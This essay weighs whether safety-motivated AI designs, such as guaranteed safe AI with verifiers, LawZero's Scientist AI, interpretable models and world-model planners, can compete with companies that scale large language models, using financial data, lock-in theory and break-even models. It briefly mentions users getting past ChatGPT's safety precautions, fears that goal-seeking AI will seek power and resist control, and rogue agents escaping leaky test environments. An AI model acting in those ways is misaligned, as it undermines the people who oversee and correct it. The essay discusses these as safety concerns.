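# Can AI Designed for Safety Outcompete the Companies That Scale Large Models?

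## What are the safety-motivated alternatives, and what would count as winning?

Most of the artificial intelligence that people use in 2026 runs on large language models, programs that learn from enormous quantities of text to predict which words come next. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, lead the field by training ever larger general models with ever more computing power. These companies are the *scaling incumbents*, and the most capable general models available at any given time are *frontier models*. Other researchers and companies work on *alternative designs* based on different principles. Such a design is *safety-motivated* if its builders chose it at least partly because they expect it to be easier to understand, constrain or verify. Some of these designs are already products, while others exist only as mathematics.

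### How developers make a scaled language model

A developer starts with a neural network, a long series of arithmetic operations whose results depend on adjustable numbers called parameters. Large models have hundreds of billions of them. In pretraining, the network receives passages from the internet and digitised books, and computes a probability for each possible next word or word fragment. An algorithm then adjusts every parameter slightly to make the actual continuation more likely, and the process repeats across the whole collection.

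The developer then shapes the model's behaviour by having people rate its answers and adjusting its parameters to favour the ones they like. The developer also sets the model coding and mathematics tasks that a program can mark, and reinforces the answers that pass. The Transformer news article *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* credits this last step with much of the recent progress in reasoning, coding and computer use.

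Nobody writes down the rules that a finished model follows, so nobody can look them up afterwards. Good answers are also weak evidence of what goes on inside. Transformer describes two experiments with contrasting results. In 2022 researchers trained a small language model on lists of moves from the board game Othello and found a representation of the board in its internal activity, although it had never seen one. In a more recent study, models learned to predict driving directions in New York City almost flawlessly, yet their internal map of the city was full of nonsensical routes. Proof is harder still because, according to *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025), the networks are highly non-linear statistical models of often chaotic processes such as human behaviour.

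Developers therefore rely on testing. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) notes that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before release, yet users found ways around its safety precautions within a day. Tests can reveal real problems, but a test suite has a finite number of questions, and finding no problems gives little evidence about how the model would handle the questions left out.

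### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues would like AI to go the way of the bridge. About a quarter of the bridges that engineers built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. Their proposal for AI is a family of designs that they call guaranteed safe. A system belongs to it if it comes with a quantitative safety guarantee, which three components produce together:

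- a *world model*, a mathematical description of how the system affects its surroundings, including what its builders are unsure of;
- a *safety specification*, a precise statement of which effects are acceptable;
- a *verifier*, a procedure that establishes how far the system meets the specification, given the world model.

Under the definition, the specification should encode how much risk society accepts, ideally after collective deliberation. The world model should cover every future effect relevant to the specification and err on the side of caution. The guarantee can be a formal proof, an upper limit on the probability of failure, or an estimate that converges on such a limit with more computation.

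Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component. World models range from level 0 (none) to level 5, where the specification has to hold in every possible world. Level 1 is a learned black-box simulator, and level 3 is a causal model that human experts have fully audited. Verifiers range from level 0 to level 10. Ad hoc testing is level 1, and strong guarantees begin at level 8, where the verifier can quantify how much of the space of possible situations it has not yet covered.

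This scheme can use any AI, even one that nobody can interpret, as long as the verifier passes it. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), written for ARIA, a British government research agency, describes a version in which frontier models do most of the work. They help draft the world model, search for the proofs and serve as the basis for the controller, while a small, separately verified program checks the result. The most developed safety-motivated alternative therefore relies partly on models from the companies it might compete with.

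Dalrymple and colleagues answer the objection that the world is too complicated to model by arguing that a model can represent its own uncertainty, and that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, which a world model makes explicit. That is a fair defence of the principle, but it is less help to someone with a product to sell. The scheme suits machinery far better than conversation. They themselves doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both readable and highly accurate, and they admit how hard it would be to specify that a chatbot must never give harmful advice.

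They argue that the *safety cost*, the extra expense or lost performance of the safer design, should fall over time. Specifications and proof methods carry over from one system to the next, whereas a developer has to repeat a rigorous test programme for each new system.

### A battery on a power grid

Asked in The Cognitive Revolution's *Guaranteed Safe AI?* what a guarantee would look like, co-author Ben Goldhaber gave the example of power infrastructure, with perhaps a one-in-a-million chance that the system leaves its specified limits. A toy case with invented figures shows how the parts work.

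A grid operator owns a battery that can deliver 50 megawatts (MW) and loses 5% of its energy on the way out. Every 15 minutes a learned controller decides how hard to run it. The world model is a single equation. If the battery holds $E$ megawatt-hours (MWh) and the controller discharges it at $p$ MW, then a quarter of an hour later it holds

$$E' = E - \frac{0.25\,p}{0.95}$$

The meter is imperfect, so the model also allows the true value of $E$ to lie anywhere within 2 MWh of the reading.

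*How AI Can Prevent Blackouts* (Dalrymple, 2025) gives a typical requirement, which is to always keep a certain number of minutes of backup power. The specification in this example requires 30 minutes at full output. To deliver those 25 MWh, the battery must always hold at least 26.3 MWh.

Suppose the meter reads 40 MWh and the controller proposes to discharge at 50 MW. The equation gives 26.8 MWh afterwards, which is above the floor, so an ordinary test would pass the proposal. But the verifier must check every value the model allows, and it rejects the proposal because a battery that really holds 38 MWh would end at 24.8 MWh, below the floor. A discharge at 40 MW would leave at least 27.5 MWh, so it passes. After a rejection the battery idles, which uses no energy in this model. By induction, a battery that starts above the floor, and at each step either takes an action that passes the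 check or idles, never drops below it.

Real grids have far more variables. Engineers can analyse them with reachability analysis, which computes a region guaranteed to contain every possible trajectory (*Power System CBFs*, 2026). With learned controllers, the guarantee is usually probabilistic. In *Reinforcement Learning for Robust Ageing-Aware Control of Li-ion Battery Systems*, Coppola, Touloujian and colleagues (2025) trained controllers by trial and error on a detailed physics simulation to charge a lithium-ion cell quickly without ageing it too fast. The cell had to reach a goal state within a fixed number of steps while avoiding unsafe states. A verifier sampled simulated charging runs, and its findings guided how the system should switch between controllers. The result is a minimum probability, at a confidence level the engineers choose, that a new run stays within the behaviour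 the verifier has covered. This guarantee applies to a simulation of one cell, not to a physical cell or a grid.

That last restriction applies to the whole family. The proof for the toy battery does not cover fire, a hacked meter, or an ageing battery whose losses have risen from 5% to 8%. Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for this risk. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each step, a property proved for $n$ steps holds in reality with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. The toy controller makes 96 decisions a day, so with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a modelling error at each, the guaranteed probability is 99% after a day and 3% after a year. Most modelling errors would do no harm, so the true odds are much better, but the proof does not guarantee them. This is why Dalrymple wants operators to monitor continuously whether the real setting still matches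 the model.

The specification can also cover the wrong thing. The blackout in mainland Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 shows the problem, although it was not an AI failure. The trade publication Digital Substation reports that the grid had passed its coordination calculations all morning as "N-1 secure", meaning that it could survive the loss of any single component. Then generators began to disconnect because the voltage was too high, which pushed it higher and disconnected more of them. According to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), the official expert panel's report, this was Europe's first blackout from overvoltage, and automatic defence plans switched on as designed but could not stop it. A battery with a flawless certificate for its energy reserve would have complied with its specification throughout. Dalrymple, writing before the panel reported,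 used the blackout to argue for verified AI, but the essay's sample rule on voltage is that it must never drop too low. A working specification would also have an upper limit, but somebody still has to think of each limit and set it correctly.

### Predictors, readable models, planners and hybrids

Another family of designs tries to remove goals from the AI altogether. The leading example is Scientist AI, from Yoshua Bengio's organisation LawZero. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. Its training data separates facts from claims. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), when a company announces that its product is safe, the system records that the company made the announcement but leaves open whether the product is safe. Training also never rewards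 a prediction for what happens after people act on it, so it gives the system no incentive to steer them. Any actions come from ordinary, auditable code, and the predictor can block those it rates as too likely to cause harm.

Bengio and colleagues prove that, under stated assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. Their proof does not cover honest mistakes or deliberate misuse. The step that sorts facts from claims exists so far only as a list of requirements.

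Models that are *interpretable by construction* produce outputs that a user can trace to factors people understand. One common method puts a layer of named concepts between input and answer. The network scores the input on each concept, and those scores determine the output, so a user can see which concept mattered and switch it off. Steerling-8B, a language model from the company Guide Labs, uses a version of this method. The method's weakness is that the list of concepts may lack something the task needs. The designer must then either accept worse answers or add an unlabelled channel, whose contents are as opaque as before. More radically, the online essay *Research Agenda* proposes compressing data about the world into a model written in readable code, with no agent attached. It describes one of the plan's three subproblems as nearly untouched.

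*Active inference* comes from neuroscience, chiefly from the work of Karl Friston, and the company VERSES has built products on it. The agent keeps an explicit probabilistic model of hidden causes and of the observations they produce. It scores each possible plan $\pi$ by a quantity known as expected free energy,

$$G(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}[\ln P(o)] \;-\; \mathbb{E}[\text{information gain}],$$

where $P(o)$ is high for observations $o$ that the designer wants the agent to bring about. The plan with the lowest score wins, so the agent pursues those outcomes and also explores when it is uncertain. Advocates see a safety advantage in the fact that beliefs and preferences are separate quantities that an engineer can read and edit. Choosing the preferences well is still the engineer's problem, and so is building a model rich enough for anything large.

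World-model planners also predict before they act, but they learn the model from video and other sensory data. The best-known architecture, JEPA, is the work of Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist and now at the start-up AMI Labs. According to Transformer, JEPA compresses what it observes into an abstract summary and predicts the next summary, whereas a generative model would predict every pixel. A planner can then try out actions inside the model and discard those with bad predicted results. In a talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, LeCun called such systems "controllable and safe by design" and contrasted them with language models, which developers make safe by fine-tuning. But constraints on predicted outcomes are only as reliable as the predictions, and a world model that a neural network has learned from video is a black box, which would put it at level 1 on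 Dalrymple and colleagues' scale.

Hybrid systems combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. Yuan Cao, co-founder of Unreasonable Labs, argues that a language model alone can only recombine what it has stored and needs a symbolic procedure to produce new ideas. The company's showpiece was a strong, light, flexible sheet patterned on a butterfly's wing. When Transformer's journalists gave the same problem to Claude Opus 4.8, a general-purpose model, it produced something similar that looked passable to them.

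The simpler kind of hybrid has a clearer safety case. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) sets out a design rule for power systems: the language model takes requests and plans the work, while trusted solvers do all the arithmetic and check each answer against physical limits. Correctness then depends on the whole system, not just the language model.

### Why people build them

Bengio and LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, and both have left mainstream AI development to pursue their own designs, for nearly opposite reasons. Bengio and colleagues fear that systems with goals of their own will seek power and resist control. Forlini (2026) reports in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* that LeCun is not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity and blames recent incidents with rogue agents on leaky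 test environments. LeCun instead objects that language models will not reach human-level intelligence, and Brown University (2026) quotes him calling the industry's bet that they will "complete BS." The evidence to date counts against his view, since Transformer finds little sign that scaling is about to stop working.

AMI's design still counts as safety-motivated, because LeCun expects it to be more controllable. Other alternatives do not qualify. David Silver, who led reinforcement learning research at Google DeepMind, has raised over $1 billion for Ineffable Intelligence, which aims to build superintelligence through trial and error, without human data. Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind scientist, told Transformer that such systems may be more dangerous than language models, which at least absorb roughly normal human values from their training text.

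Motive probably matters most when money is short, because a founder who fears loss of control has more reason to keep a constraint that reduces sales than one who wanted a more capable machine all along.

### Four meanings of winning

Suppose a start-up sells the battery controller described above, with its certificate. It could succeed in four quite different senses.

*Replacement* is what LeCun's forecast implies. Customers who now pay for general models to write, program and analyse would buy the alternative instead, and the incumbents would lose their main business or rebuild it on the new design. An alternative has to do most of what a frontier model does to replace it, so the battery company cannot win in this sense, however good its proofs are.

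A *profitable niche* requires much less. The company earns more than it spends, year after year, in a market where customers will pay for its kind of assurance, while general models prevail everywhere else. The electricity grid might be such a market. PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex*, the web page of a research project on flexible electricity demand, attributes the absence of learned multi-agent controllers from the industry to their lack of safety guarantees. If that is right, certifying these controllers as safe would open up new business without taking any from OpenAI. Investment does not count, since a company can raise money without having any customers.

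*Absorption* means that an incumbent adopts the rival's useful feature, leaving customers no reason to buy the rival's product separately. For example, Google might add a battery model and a proof checker to its general system, and utilities would stop buying from the start-up. Designs that already use a frontier model as a component are especially vulnerable. The founders lose unless the incumbent buys their company. Absorption could be the best of the four outcomes for safety, because the feature would reach far more users, but it could be nearly worthless if the incumbent uses the checker only for batteries and leaves its general models unchanged.

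*Changed practice* is the outcome many safety-minded builders care about most. It means that incumbents start to train, test or release their own models differently because the alternative exists. Once one company has certified a controller, a regulator may demand certificates from every company, or large customers may require them in their contracts. The start-up might go bankrupt in the meantime and still have won in this sense. Dalrymple's programme aims for a change of this kind. The idea is that rival developers might find it in their own interest to agree to use only systems with quantitative guarantees, if those systems could deliver more than 5% of the economic value of unconstrained AI and make the world safe from rogue AI in under 15 years. Both thresholds come from a simplified game-theoretic model.

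## How large is the advantage of the companies that scale?

Whichever of these outcomes the battery company hopes for, it has to compete with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for customers, engineers and money. Each of the three has only a fairly small and short-lived advantage over the others, but they share a larger one over anyone with a different design, which is harder to measure.

### The incumbents' finances in late 2026

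*Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports, from the company's amended filing for its stock market listing, that Anthropic's revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. The company made an operating loss of $567 million, which it attributes mainly to expensive short-term purchases of computing power. Its net loss was $23.3 billion, but Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, attributes $21.9 billion of that to non-cash changes in the value of convertible notes and similar instruments.

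OpenAI is smaller and loses far more. Its revenue rose by nearly 50% to $10 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*, while its operating loss grew from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) gives both figures. The operating loss excludes $2.6 billion of share-based pay, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026).

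| Third quarter of 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $17.0bn | $10.0bn |
| Growth on the previous quarter | 47% | nearly 50% |
| Adjusted operating margin, before share-based pay | +15% | −109% |
| Operating loss, after share-based pay | $0.6bn | about $13.5bn |

(Anthropic's adjusted margin also leaves out $2 billion in charges for matching its employees' donations.)

Google pays for its models out of the profits of a much older business, advertising.

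The companies that scale have the advantage of being able to keep spending, even without secure profits. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) quotes *The Wall Street Journal*'s judgment that OpenAI "remains far off from profitability". Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, well over a hundred times what David Silver's Ineffable Intelligence has raised. The ability to keep spending depends on investors' confidence, which can weaken. Landymore reports that in October OpenAI put its annualised revenue at about $50 billion, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month before.

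### Fixed costs and the next model

Training a model costs the same whether a thousand people use it or a billion. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in the first half of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $16.28 billion and spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure to develop future models, but only $2.4 billion on computing to serve its customers. That is about 60 cents of each dollar of revenue for research computing and 15 cents for serving customers. A rival with a tenth of the revenue would have to spend nearly six dollars on research computing for every dollar it earned to match Anthropic's budget.

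Serving customers has also become cheaper relative to sales. Anthropic's revenue for the half-year was 14 times what it was a year earlier, but its serving costs were 2.35 times as high. This implies that serving costs fell from about 88 cents per dollar of revenue to 15. Size alone does not explain the fall, since chips, software and models all improved over the year.

Revenue also helps to pay for the next model, which brings in more revenue. The Information links OpenAI's rebound to demand for its newer models and business products. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes much of Anthropic's slower growth to a "rough patch" in the quality of its models relative to its competitors'. If both are right, customers respond to a better or worse model within a few months. Anthropic hopes to strengthen the cycle by having its AI do more of the research on later models. Mowshowitz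 calls this the core of the business plan, and notes that the company expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails.

Large buyers also get better terms on computing power. Anthropic told investors that short-term capacity "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under its multi-year deals, and few start-ups can sign a multi-year deal for a data centre. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. At the current rate, a start-up that bought the same amount of computing power every year would see its share of new purchases shrink by 60% annually. Capacity to run AI agents has grown faster. Epoch AI's *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year* (2026) estimates that it rose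 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, counting all the chips sold to date.

The spending is a risk as well as a strength. Anthropic has committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, which equals 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. But Kahn reports that many of its customers can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice.

A fall in demand would therefore hurt Anthropic badly, but it might not help a rival. A company that must pay for its chips whether or not anyone uses them is better off selling their output cheaply than leaving them idle. Nolan reports that price cuts and discounts already took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue between the second and third quarters. If this became a price war, a small general-purpose competitor would probably fail before the incumbents did.

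This matters little to a company that does not need a comparable model. The battery controller's world model, for example, is one equation, and the controller's fixed costs are mainly the salaries of the people who write and check the specification.

### Data and talent

Usage data is probably the hardest advantage for outsiders to assess. A developer with millions of users can see where its model fails and write new training tasks to fix those failures. By Sacra's count, more than 11,900 Anthropic customers each brought in at least $100,000 over the year to September 2026, and about 40 million smaller customers made up the remaining 26% of revenue. But business contracts commonly forbid the developer to train on the customer's data, so the highest-paying customers may contribute the least to training. Chat records are also of little use for controlling a battery. The valuable data for that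 task are measurements from real batteries, which belong to the batteries' operators.

The advantage in talent is easier to measure. OpenAI's share-based pay came to $2.6 billion in a single quarter, more than twice the roughly $1 billion that Ineffable has raised in total. A start-up cannot match that pay, but it can attract people who, like Bengio and LeCun, would rather work on a different design.

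### The hardware lottery

Engineers design most AI chips specifically to multiply large grids of numbers extremely fast, and language models consist almost entirely of such multiplications. Hooker (2020) argues in *The Hardware Lottery* that research ideas have often succeeded because they suited the available hardware and software, not because they were better than the alternatives. A good idea can look like a failure for years because the right hardware for it doesn't exist. Hooker expects the problem to get worse as chips become more specialised, because pursuing ideas outside the mainstream will become more expensive.

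A program searching for a mathematical proof, for example, tries a step, checks the result and then chooses the next step. Because it makes many small decisions that depend on earlier ones, a chip designed for huge multiplications spends most of the search waiting. If a language model keeps 50% of the chip busy and the proof search keeps 5% busy, each useful operation in the proof search costs ten times as much. Software adds to the gap, because standard programming libraries contain highly tuned code for the operations that language models use, while builders of unusual designs have to write and tune much of their code from scratch.

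Some of the alternative designs are at a greater disadvantage than others. Scientist AI, Steerling-8B and JEPA are neural networks, or rely on them, and can use the same chips and most of the same software as large models. Active inference with explicit probabilistic models is less suited to those chips and software, as are the symbolic parts of hybrid systems. Verifiers often run on ordinary processors, which are cheap and have had decades of development. For a small problem like the battery, the choice of chip hardly matters.

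Hooker's argument makes it hard to tell how much of the language model's success is due to merit. A less accidental explanation is what the computer scientist Rich Sutton called the "bitter lesson", that methods that can use more and more computing power tend to beat those that rely on hand-built knowledge. The two explanations are compatible. Even if language models won on merit, the industry has since spent enormous sums on chips and software that suit them, and any successor has to overcome that advantage.

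### Will one company end up with the market?

High fixed costs and low running costs normally favour market concentration. In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023), Jai Vipra and Anton Korinek argued that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, meaning that one company can serve it more cheaply than several, but that competition among less capable models would be intense. Their later paper, *Concentrating Intelligence* (2025), describes fierce competition among the leaders too, but warns that economies of scale could still tip the market towards one of them. *AI and the Economy* (2026) finds that AI lowers some barriers to entry, but that its economies of scale strengthen the dominant firms.

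So far, no single company has come to dominate the market. Three large developers compete at the frontier, and prices are falling. However, the number of competitors is an imperfect guide to their power. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on chokepoints in the supply chain, cites the economist Carl Shapiro's point that a market may be concentrated simply because efficient firms have won customers.

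However, competition among the incumbents reduces the profit available to a newcomer. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025) uses a standard model in which a firm's market power is proportional to $1/m$, where $m$ is the number of equal competitors. Going from one company to three cuts market power by two-thirds, whereas going from three to four cuts it by only a twelfth of the original level. A fourth general-purpose developer would face almost the same fixed costs as the others, with most of the monopoly profit already gone. A newcomer therefore has more reason to look for a niche than to enter the general market.

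### Arthur's model of competing technologies

These advantages explain why one company might stay ahead of another. For the alternatives, it matters more how an entire technology can stay ahead of another. The economist W. Brian Arthur studied this question in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), which analysed *increasing returns*, the condition in which a technology becomes more attractive the more people have already adopted it.

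Let A be an alternative design and B the scaled language model. A customer who likes A better on its merits gets

$$a + r\,n_A \;\text{ from A,} \qquad b + r\,n_B \;\text{ from B,}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the values of the two technologies to this customer before anyone else has adopted them, $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the numbers of earlier adopters, and $r$ is the benefit that each earlier adopter adds. The customer switches to B once

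$$n_B - n_A > \frac{a-b}{r}.$$

With $a = 10$, $b = 8$ and $r = 0.1$, the threshold is 20. When B is 20 adopters ahead, the two options are equally good for someone who prefers A. If B gains one more adopter, that person buys B.

In the full model, half the customers prefer A and half prefer B, and they arrive in random order. The second group's values mirror the first group's, and anyone who is indifferent picks the leader. At first everyone follows their own taste, so each customer widens or narrows the gap between the two technologies by one, at random. Once the gap reaches 20 in either direction, every later customer chooses the leader, which is called *lock-in*. From an even start, each technology has a 50% chance of winning, and lock-in takes 400 customers on average. A's chance falls to 25% if B begins 10 adopters ahead, and to 12.5% if B begins 15 ahead.

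Those odds apply before lock-in. Afterwards, quality matters less and less. If B leads by 1,000 adopters, a customer must value A on its merits by over 100 points more than B to choose A, whereas a 2-point preference was enough at the beginning. Arthur (1983) points out in the earlier working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, that small subsidies are useless by then. His examples of lock-in include the QWERTY keyboard and the narrow gauge of British railways, and other economists have given a similar account of nuclear reactors.

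Arthur's model assumes that customers choose once and never switch, whereas Anthropic's customers can leave almost at will. But a customer who leaves Anthropic for OpenAI is still using a scaled language model. In Arthur's terms, both companies add to $n_B$, as do the engineers who learn to work with such models, the chips that suit them and the office software that connects to them. So customers can change supplier freely while the industry as a whole stays with one design.

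The model also assumes that the benefits of adoption never level off. Arthur noted that if they do, both technologies can survive. They can also share a market when customers' circumstances differ enough. Cotton mills used two kinds of spinning machine side by side into the 1920s because one worked well with a narrow range of cotton grades, while the other was less efficient but could handle a wider range. A utility that needs a certificate may be in a similar position. If the certificate is worth 50 points to it and $r$ is 0.1, the scaled design needs a lead of 500 adopters to win it over, and if a regulator will not accept an uncertified controller, no lead is large enough.

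### How common is harmful lock-in?

Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, accept that early choices constrain later ones but think this seldom leaves people with a worse technology they could have avoided. Sometimes the options were equally good, and sometimes the choice proves to be a mistake that nobody could have known about at the time. They count it as a market failure only if somebody knew, or could have found out, that a better option was feasible and people still did not get it.

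Liebowitz and Margolis test this on an example of Arthur's. The first adopter gets a benefit of 10 from one technology and 4 from another, so everyone picks the first technology and it takes the market. But the second technology's benefits grow faster, and it would have been better for everyone once more than 30 people used it. Liebowitz and Margolis reply that buyers who expect a large market would choose the second technology at once. If buyers lack that foresight, an investor who has it could profit by acquiring the rights, selling at a loss to early adopters and recovering the money from later ones. Harmful lock-in therefore requires someone to know about the better option and pass up the profit.

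Liebowitz and Margolis's main historical case is the contest between Betamax and VHS, which many people cite as a victory for the worse product. Sony's Betamax had almost no competition in the American market for nearly two years, but its first tapes held only one hour. The VHS machines that RCA began selling in the summer of 1977 could record for four hours, and within months VHS was outselling Betamax. According to Liebowitz and Margolis, the formats were otherwise very similar. Betamax lost its lead because VHS had a longer recording time, an advantage that buyers wanted and could easily see.

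This is encouraging for an alternative design that is better for its users. Investors have already put large sums into LeCun's and Silver's companies, which is the kind of bet Liebowitz and Margolis have in mind. If those designs fail, it will be hard to blame the failure on lock-in alone.

Liebowitz and Margolis's argument is much weaker for safety, because it relies on an owner who can charge for the benefits. If a verified controller prevents a blackout, most of the people who benefit are not the controller's customers. A utility will pay to avoid its own losses, but it has less reason to pay to prevent everyone else's unless the law makes it liable. This problem is worse for the dangers that worry Bengio, which could affect people who have never used AI. An industry could therefore stay with a less safe design even if everyone in it knew that a better one existed. They caution that problems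 that private action cannot fix may have no other remedy either. Whether that is true of AI depends on whether regulators can do better.

### How quickly a lead expires

A start-up that hoped to avoid all these problems by launching a plainly better system would have to move fast. Epoch AI's capabilities index combines many benchmarks into a single scale, and in September 2026 Epoch reported that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, if a new system starts $L$ points ahead and does not improve, the frontier catches up after about $L/14$ years, so a 7-point lead lasts about six months.

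If an entrant improves by 7 points a year, a 7-point lead lasts one year. To keep that lead indefinitely, the entrant has to improve by 14 points a year, as the incumbents do, on a fraction of their budget. The entrant also has to start further ahead if its product takes time to build. In 18 months of development, the best model will have improved by 21 points, so the founders must aim 28 points above today's best model to launch with a 7-point lead.

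In Arthur's model, a temporary lead in quality is valuable if it wins enough adopters before it disappears. A six-month lead may be enough for a popular app, but power grid operators may spend longer than that testing and approving a supplier's product.

The calculation applies only to general ability. Epoch's index does not measure whether a controller comes with a proof, or whether a user can trace an answer to its causes. A frontier model could gain 14 points and still offer neither. The battery company's lead will last until a general system can produce an equally good certificate, or until customers stop caring about certificates, and the index does not show when either will happen. Better frontier models also do not hurt every alternative. They make ARIA's version of guaranteed safe AI cheaper to build, because it relies on them.

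### Followers with less money

Chinese developers of *open-weight models*, whose trained parameters anyone can download and adapt, are the best evidence that the incumbents' advantage has limits. They have much less money than the American leaders, yet their strongest models are only some months behind the frontier, and many American businesses use them. DeepSeek estimated in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) that the model's final training run cost under $6 million in chip rental. The estimate excludes earlier research and experiments, so the full development cost was higher. Even so, given how much Anthropic spends on research, one would expect the Chinese models to be much further behind.

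Companies that follow the leaders save money because they know what is possible before they start. They can read published methods, train on stronger models' answers and avoid repeating experiments that others have already paid for. But being a few months behind is still a serious disadvantage. On Epoch's trend, models gain 7 points in six months, and Anthropic's and OpenAI's sales suggest that customers will pay a lot for the newest models.

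These savings are available only to companies that copy the basic design. The Chinese models are also scaled language models, and they run on the same type of chip with similar software. A company building a planner around an explicit world model can borrow some of the engineering, but it has no finished system to imitate and no stronger model of the same kind to learn from. The Chinese developers have shown that a newcomer can adopt the dominant design for much less than the leaders spend. Their success makes it harder for another design to replace the scaled language model, because each of their customers is one more adopter of it.

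## When is a specialised system cheaper than a general one?

A company that cannot match the frontier models at everything may still beat them at one job. A specialised system is often much cheaper to run because it needs fewer abilities. A program that sorts insurance claims, for example, does not need to write poetry or solve equations. But somebody has to pay to build the specialised system first, whereas a customer can rent a general model by the task. Which is cheaper overall depends on the number of tasks and the consequences of errors.

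### The break-even point

Let $F$ be the cost of building the specialised system, $c$ the cost per task, $e$ the error rate and $L$ the average loss from an error. The letters $g$ and $s$ mark the general and the specialised system. Each task that moves to the specialised system saves $c_g - c_s$ in running costs and $L(e_g - e_s)$ in expected losses, so the system has paid for itself after

$$N = \frac{F}{(c_g - c_s) + L(e_g - e_s)}$$

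tasks. If the bottom of the fraction is zero or negative, it never does.

Suppose, using invented figures, that an insurer could spend $5 million on a specialised system that sorts claims. The system costs half a cent per claim, while a general model costs 5 cents. If the two are equally accurate, the insurer saves 4.5 cents per claim and breaks even after about 111 million claims. If the specialised system also makes one fewer error per thousand claims, and each error costs $100 to correct, the insurer saves another 10 cents per claim and breaks even after about 34 million.

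The general model can also offset its higher running costs by being slightly more accurate. If each error costs $100, one fewer error in every 2,200 claims is enough.

### Falling prices

If the general model's price drops to half a cent, the saving in running costs disappears. The insurer still gains 10 cents per claim from fewer errors and breaks even after 50 million claims. Without the difference in accuracy, it would never break even. A company that offers fewer errors is therefore less exposed to incumbents' price cuts than one that offers only a lower price.

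Prices usually fall gradually, which can be just as damaging. Suppose the insurer handles 60 million claims a year, the two systems are equally accurate, and the general model's price halves every year while the specialised system's running cost stays the same. The specialised system saves $2.7 million in its first year, $1.2 million in its second, $450,000 in its third and $75,000 in its fourth. After that, the general model is cheaper. The savings total about $4.4 million, so the insurer never recovers its $5 million. If the general model's price had stayed constant, the insurer would have recovered the money in under two years. If cheaper chips halved both systems' costs every year, the insurer would break even late in the fourth year.

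A specialised system's accuracy advantage may not last, since newer general models tend to make fewer mistakes. The advantage is also hard to demonstrate. If the true error rates are 0.1% and 0.2%, a standard statistical comparison needs about 23,500 checked tasks from each system for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A formal proof rules out the errors its specification covers, so the buyer needs trials only to estimate the rate of other errors. This may be the best commercial argument for verified designs.

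### Whose losses count

In the formula, $L$ is the buyer's loss, so if the insurer's customers bear $90 of each $100 error, the insurer counts only $10. Its break-even point then rises from 34 million claims to 91 million, or from 50 million to 500 million at the general system's lower price. Making the insurer liable for the whole $100 would bring both figures back down.

$L$ varies greatly between markets. It is very large for a driverless-car company such as Waymo, whose errors can kill people. It is small for theorem provers, because a checking program rejects a faulty proof and the only loss is the cost of another attempt.

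For the grid battery, $L$ could easily outweigh running costs. The controller makes about 35,000 decisions a year for each battery. Suppose it also costs $5 million to build and saves 4.5 cents in running costs per decision. With those savings alone, it would have to control about 3,200 batteries to pay for itself within a year. If a bad decision costs the utility $100,000, and the certified controller avoids one bad decision in every 100,000 decisions, it saves another dollar per decision on average and needs only about 137 batteries.

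But the utility could also use the same verifier to check each action that a general model proposes. The two controllers would then be equally safe against the errors that the verifier catches, so the choice between them would again depend mostly on running costs. The verifier is the valuable part of the product, and it does not need a specialised controller.

### Lessons from specialised chips

Specialised computer chips already compete with general ones. Thompson and Spanuth (2021), in *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology*, asked when it pays to replace a universal processor, which can run any program, with a chip designed for a narrower job. In 2018 it cost about $80 million to produce a specialised chip with the latest manufacturing technology. The gain in speed is large only for calculations that follow a regular pattern, need little access to memory, tolerate low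 numerical precision and split into many parts that can run at once.

In Thompson and Spanuth's model, a buyer can buy and keep one specialised chip, or spend the same money on a series of universal chips, each faster than the last. The specialised chip is the better choice if it delivers more computing over the whole period, which depends on how fast universal chips improve. At the peak of Moore's law, when universal chips improved by 48% a year, they could close a twofold gap in speed in under two years, but at the 8% annual rate of 2008 to 2013, this took nine years.

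| Speed advantage of the specialised chip | Chips needed to break even at 48% a year | At 8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 83,000 | 15,000 |
| 2 times | 1,000,000 | 81,000 |

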